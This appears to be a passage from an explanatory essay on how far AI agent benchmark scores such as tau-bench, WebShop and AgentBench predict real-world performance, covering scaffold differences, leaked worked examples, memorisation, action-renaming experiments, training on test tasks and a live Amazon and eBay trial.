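Scores for different models often come from different scaffolds. Of HAL's nine benchmarks, only two had earlier results for at least four of its models in the same scaffold. The scores may also come from runs with different simulated customers or task versions.

Even the same model name or setting can mean different things. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several such companies, could use a more heavily compressed copy of a model for one request than for the next. In HAL's software, "high" reasoning meant 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't publish what its own "high" setting means.

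Technical faults can look like a lack of ability. If an agent sends so many requests that the provider temporarily refuses more, and then stops without reporting the error, the benchmark records a wrong answer.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that researchers should describe the scaffold whenever they publish a score, because papers present gains of two to four points as progress when changing the scaffold can move a score by much more. The argument is sound for comparisons between models, but it matters less to a company choosing between two finished products, since each product includes its scaffold.

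### Worked examples from the test itself

A few-shot agent has worked examples in its prompt for the model to imitate. Tau-bench's official code included such an agent, and HAL at first used it for the airline tasks. The examples turned out to include tasks from the test, so the prompt contained solutions to some of the problems the models were being tested on.

Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on the runs before they discovered this using Docent, a program in which language models search large numbers of agent transcripts for particular behaviours. They had not detected the problem from the scores alone. They left the agent out of their analysis, and HAL withdrew the agent's results from the public leaderboard on 8 December 2025.

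The leak makes the withdrawn scores useless as a measure of ability, but it doesn't show how inflated they were. Worked examples can legitimately help an agent with other tasks by showing it how the tools work. Separating this benefit from the effect of the leak would require rerunning the agent with examples from outside the test.

Anyone who used the same official agent on the airline tasks has the same problem. The case also shows that tau-bench's public code needed checking as much as its answer keys did. HAL found the leak in the airline examples, so the leak is not evidence against retail results.

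### Have models seen the public tasks?

An agent with access to the web can look up the answers during the test. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer in a published dataset or paper. Tau-bench's agents can't do this, because they have only the company's tools.

A model's training data may also include the tasks, since tau-bench's tasks and AgentBench's test data are both public. Public availability doesn't show that a model has memorized the answers or that its score depends on them.

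The best evidence on whether tau-bench scores carry over is that Sierra's researchers had seen models recall its retail and airline policies. Recalling policies is different from recalling the answers to the tasks, and it becomes a problem only when the rules change or the agent works for another company. For example, an agent that remembers tau-bench's baggage allowance could apply it at an airline that allows one bag fewer.

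To test whether a model relied on memory, researchers could change the names, prices and rules while keeping each task equally difficult. The model's score should stay about the same if it worked out the answers from its prompt and tools, and fall if it relied on memory.

### Learning the work or learning the commands

Many developers improve a small model by training it to imitate recorded episodes of a stronger model completing tasks. The small model might learn how to shop, or it might learn that an episode usually begins with a certain command and ends with another. Either could produce the same score on the original test.

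Gu and colleagues separated these explanations by renaming the actions in 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym, a similar collection. They kept the tasks, what each action did and its written description the same. In one version, each action got a name with a related meaning, so "click" might become "press". In the other, the names were meaningless symbols, so the agent had to rely on the descriptions.

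Their first experiment included the AgentLM models, which are versions of Llama 2 trained on recorded AgentBench episodes.

| Model and AgentBench subset | Original names | Related words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, shopping | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, shopping | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-14B, shopping | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B, database | 42.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| AgentLM-14B, household | 40 | 30 | 0 |

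AgentLM-14B had the best shopping score of the three models when the actions had their original names, and by far the worst when the names were replaced with related words. Renaming "click" to "press" wouldn't stop a person who knew how to shop, but in a shopping example from AgentGym, a trained agent kept trying to "click" even though the environment's feedback listed only "find" and "press" as allowed actions.

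The results with related words are more convincing, because meaningless names can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to special training on these episodes. GPT-5-mini received no such training in the experiment, yet its shopping score also collapsed with symbols.

In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues trained newer models on AgentGym episodes and tested them before and after.

| Model and environment | Before training | After training | After, related words | After, symbols |
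|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, shopping | 9.6 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, science experiments | 38.7 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, household | 50.5 | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

In shopping, Qwen kept more than nine-tenths of its gain after the renaming, so it had learned much more than the names of the buttons. In the science environment, Gemma kept less than half of its gain. In the household tasks, the trained Qwen did worse with new names than the untrained model, which scored 49.0 with related words and 45.0 with symbols. Training on recorded episodes can therefore teach a model how to do the task, which command names to use, or both, and a higher score on the original test doesn't show which.

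The researchers also offered agents the old and new action names side by side. In the household tasks, one AgentLM model used the old names about 15 times as often as the new ones. It showed no preference in the shopping tasks, even though renaming the actions there had drastically lowered AgentLM's scores, so a preference for the old names can't fully explain that drop.

When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, its database score at first rose with the original names and fell with new ones. The score with new names later recovered. A developer who watched only the original test might stop training before that recovery and keep a version that handles new names less well.

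### Practising on tau-bench

A model can also learn from its own attempts, through reinforcement learning. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on all 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of tau-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer. Training went through the tasks 25 times, with eight attempts at each task every time, for a total of 200 attempts per task. The researchers rewarded only task completion because they found that also requiring certain facts in the messages made learning harder.

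Most of their models first trained on about 2,000 synthetic episodes from other settings. One version of Qwen3-32B skipped this stage, so its results show the effect of training on tau-bench alone. The Berkeley test in the last row checks function calls over several turns of conversation.

| Test | Before training | After tau-bench practice only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | 50.2 | 61.6 | 67.3 |
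| τ²-bench airline | 23.5 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Berkeley function calling, multi-turn | 19.6 | 19.3 | 28.4 |

Practice raised the retail and airline scores by 11 and 18 points, but those tests are revised versions of domains the model had practised in. In telecom, which was new to it, the score rose by about three points, or four tasks. Practice did not raise the Berkeley score, so the improvement there after both stages depended on the synthetic episodes.

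Zhao and colleagues say their models generalise strongly, and one result supports this. After both stages, the model passed 45% of individual telecom checks, up from 24%. It got further with unfamiliar repairs, though it rarely completed more of them. The success rates still suggest that most of what it learned was specific to retail and airline service.

### When training on a benchmark is fair preparation

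Whether this kind of training is legitimate depends on what the score is meant to show. A shop might train an agent on its own tools and rules, just as it would train a new employee. If the agent then handles new requests in that shop, its success is real, even if it would fail in another shop whose tools have different names.

WebShop supports a claim of this kind because it keeps its training and test requests separate. A good test score after training shows that an agent can handle new requests of the same sort in the same shop. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 72.6% on the original retail tasks, but it had trained on those same tasks, so the score is little evidence of how it would do with new customers.

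Neither result shows how well an agent would perform in a setting where it had not trained. Leaderboards that mix specialists with general models are therefore hard to interpret. For example, a Qwen model trained on AgentBench's subsets finished above much larger models without that training. The specialist may be the better choice for those environments but worse for anything else. Developers can reveal the difference by keeping a whole domain out of training, as Zhao and colleagues did with telecom, or by renaming the tools before the test.

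### WebShop's agents on Amazon and eBay

In 2022, Yao and colleagues ran agents from WebShop, their simulated shop, on the real Amazon and eBay websites with no further training and only two small additions to the code. The agents attempted 100 of the test requests on each site, and the researchers scored the purchases by hand with WebShop's reward formula.

| Success rate | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
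|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Model trained on human examples | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 50.0% (average workers), 59.6% (experts) | 65% | 40% |

The trained models did about as well on Amazon as in the simulation and somewhat worse on eBay. With 100 requests, the margin of error for these scores is about eight points, so the true drop on eBay could be small. People also did much worse on eBay than on Amazon, which suggests suitable products were harder to find there.

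The advantage over the simple rule, which buys the first search result, carried over less well. In WebShop, the model after reinforcement learning succeeded three times as often as the rule. On Amazon, it succeeded on 25 requests and the rule on 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues attribute the rule's better result on Amazon to the site's search engine. In WebShop, the agents had learned, among other things, to make up for a poor search engine, which helps less when the search engine is good. The trained model still had a clear lead on task score, 66 to 46.

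Hand scoring makes the live results harder to compare with the simulated ones, because it had raised the experts' average in WebShop by eight points. If the researchers scored the live purchases as leniently, the agents' performance may have dropped more between the simulation and the live sites than the table shows.

The trial is good evidence that skills learned in a simulated shop can work on a real website. But Amazon was an easy test, since WebShop's products came from there. The small trained models of 2022 also work very differently from current agents.

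### What evidence from deployment would have to show

None of the papers that introduced tau-bench, OfficeBench, WebShop and AgentBench compares benchmark scores with the results of agents in regular use at companies. Neither OfficeBench nor AgentBench has a test like WebShop's Amazon trial. The two studies in which people played tau-bench's customers come closer to real customer service, but they also used invented companies.

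Real systems also break in ways the benchmarks mostly leave out. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists slow or missing replies, limits on the number of requests, incomplete data and changes to a database's layout. Rabanser and colleagues simulated some faults on tau-bench, but acknowledge that they didn't test changes to a database's layout or new versions of a company's software interface. An agent could pass every airline task and still fail after an update renames a field.

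Two agents with the same success rate could also cost a company very different amounts, because the rate counts all failures equally. The behaviours that Kapoor and colleagues found in agents' transcripts included booking a flight with the wrong credit card. That counts the same as politely giving up, although an airline would much prefer that the agent give up.

To test directly whether scores carry over to real use, a company could run several agents on the benchmark and then randomly assign its customers to them. It could check a sample of cases by hand and count wrong refunds, repeated complaints and conversations that a human had to take over. Customer ratings would not be enough, because ratings were only weakly related to whether tau-bench's agents had completed the task.

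Such a study would need more than a handful of agents. By chance alone, three agents would rank in the same order on the benchmark and in the company one time in six, and five agents one time in 120. The study would also need some mediocre agents. Companies tend to deploy only agents that already score well, and when scores are nearly equal, even a useful benchmark would appear to predict very little.
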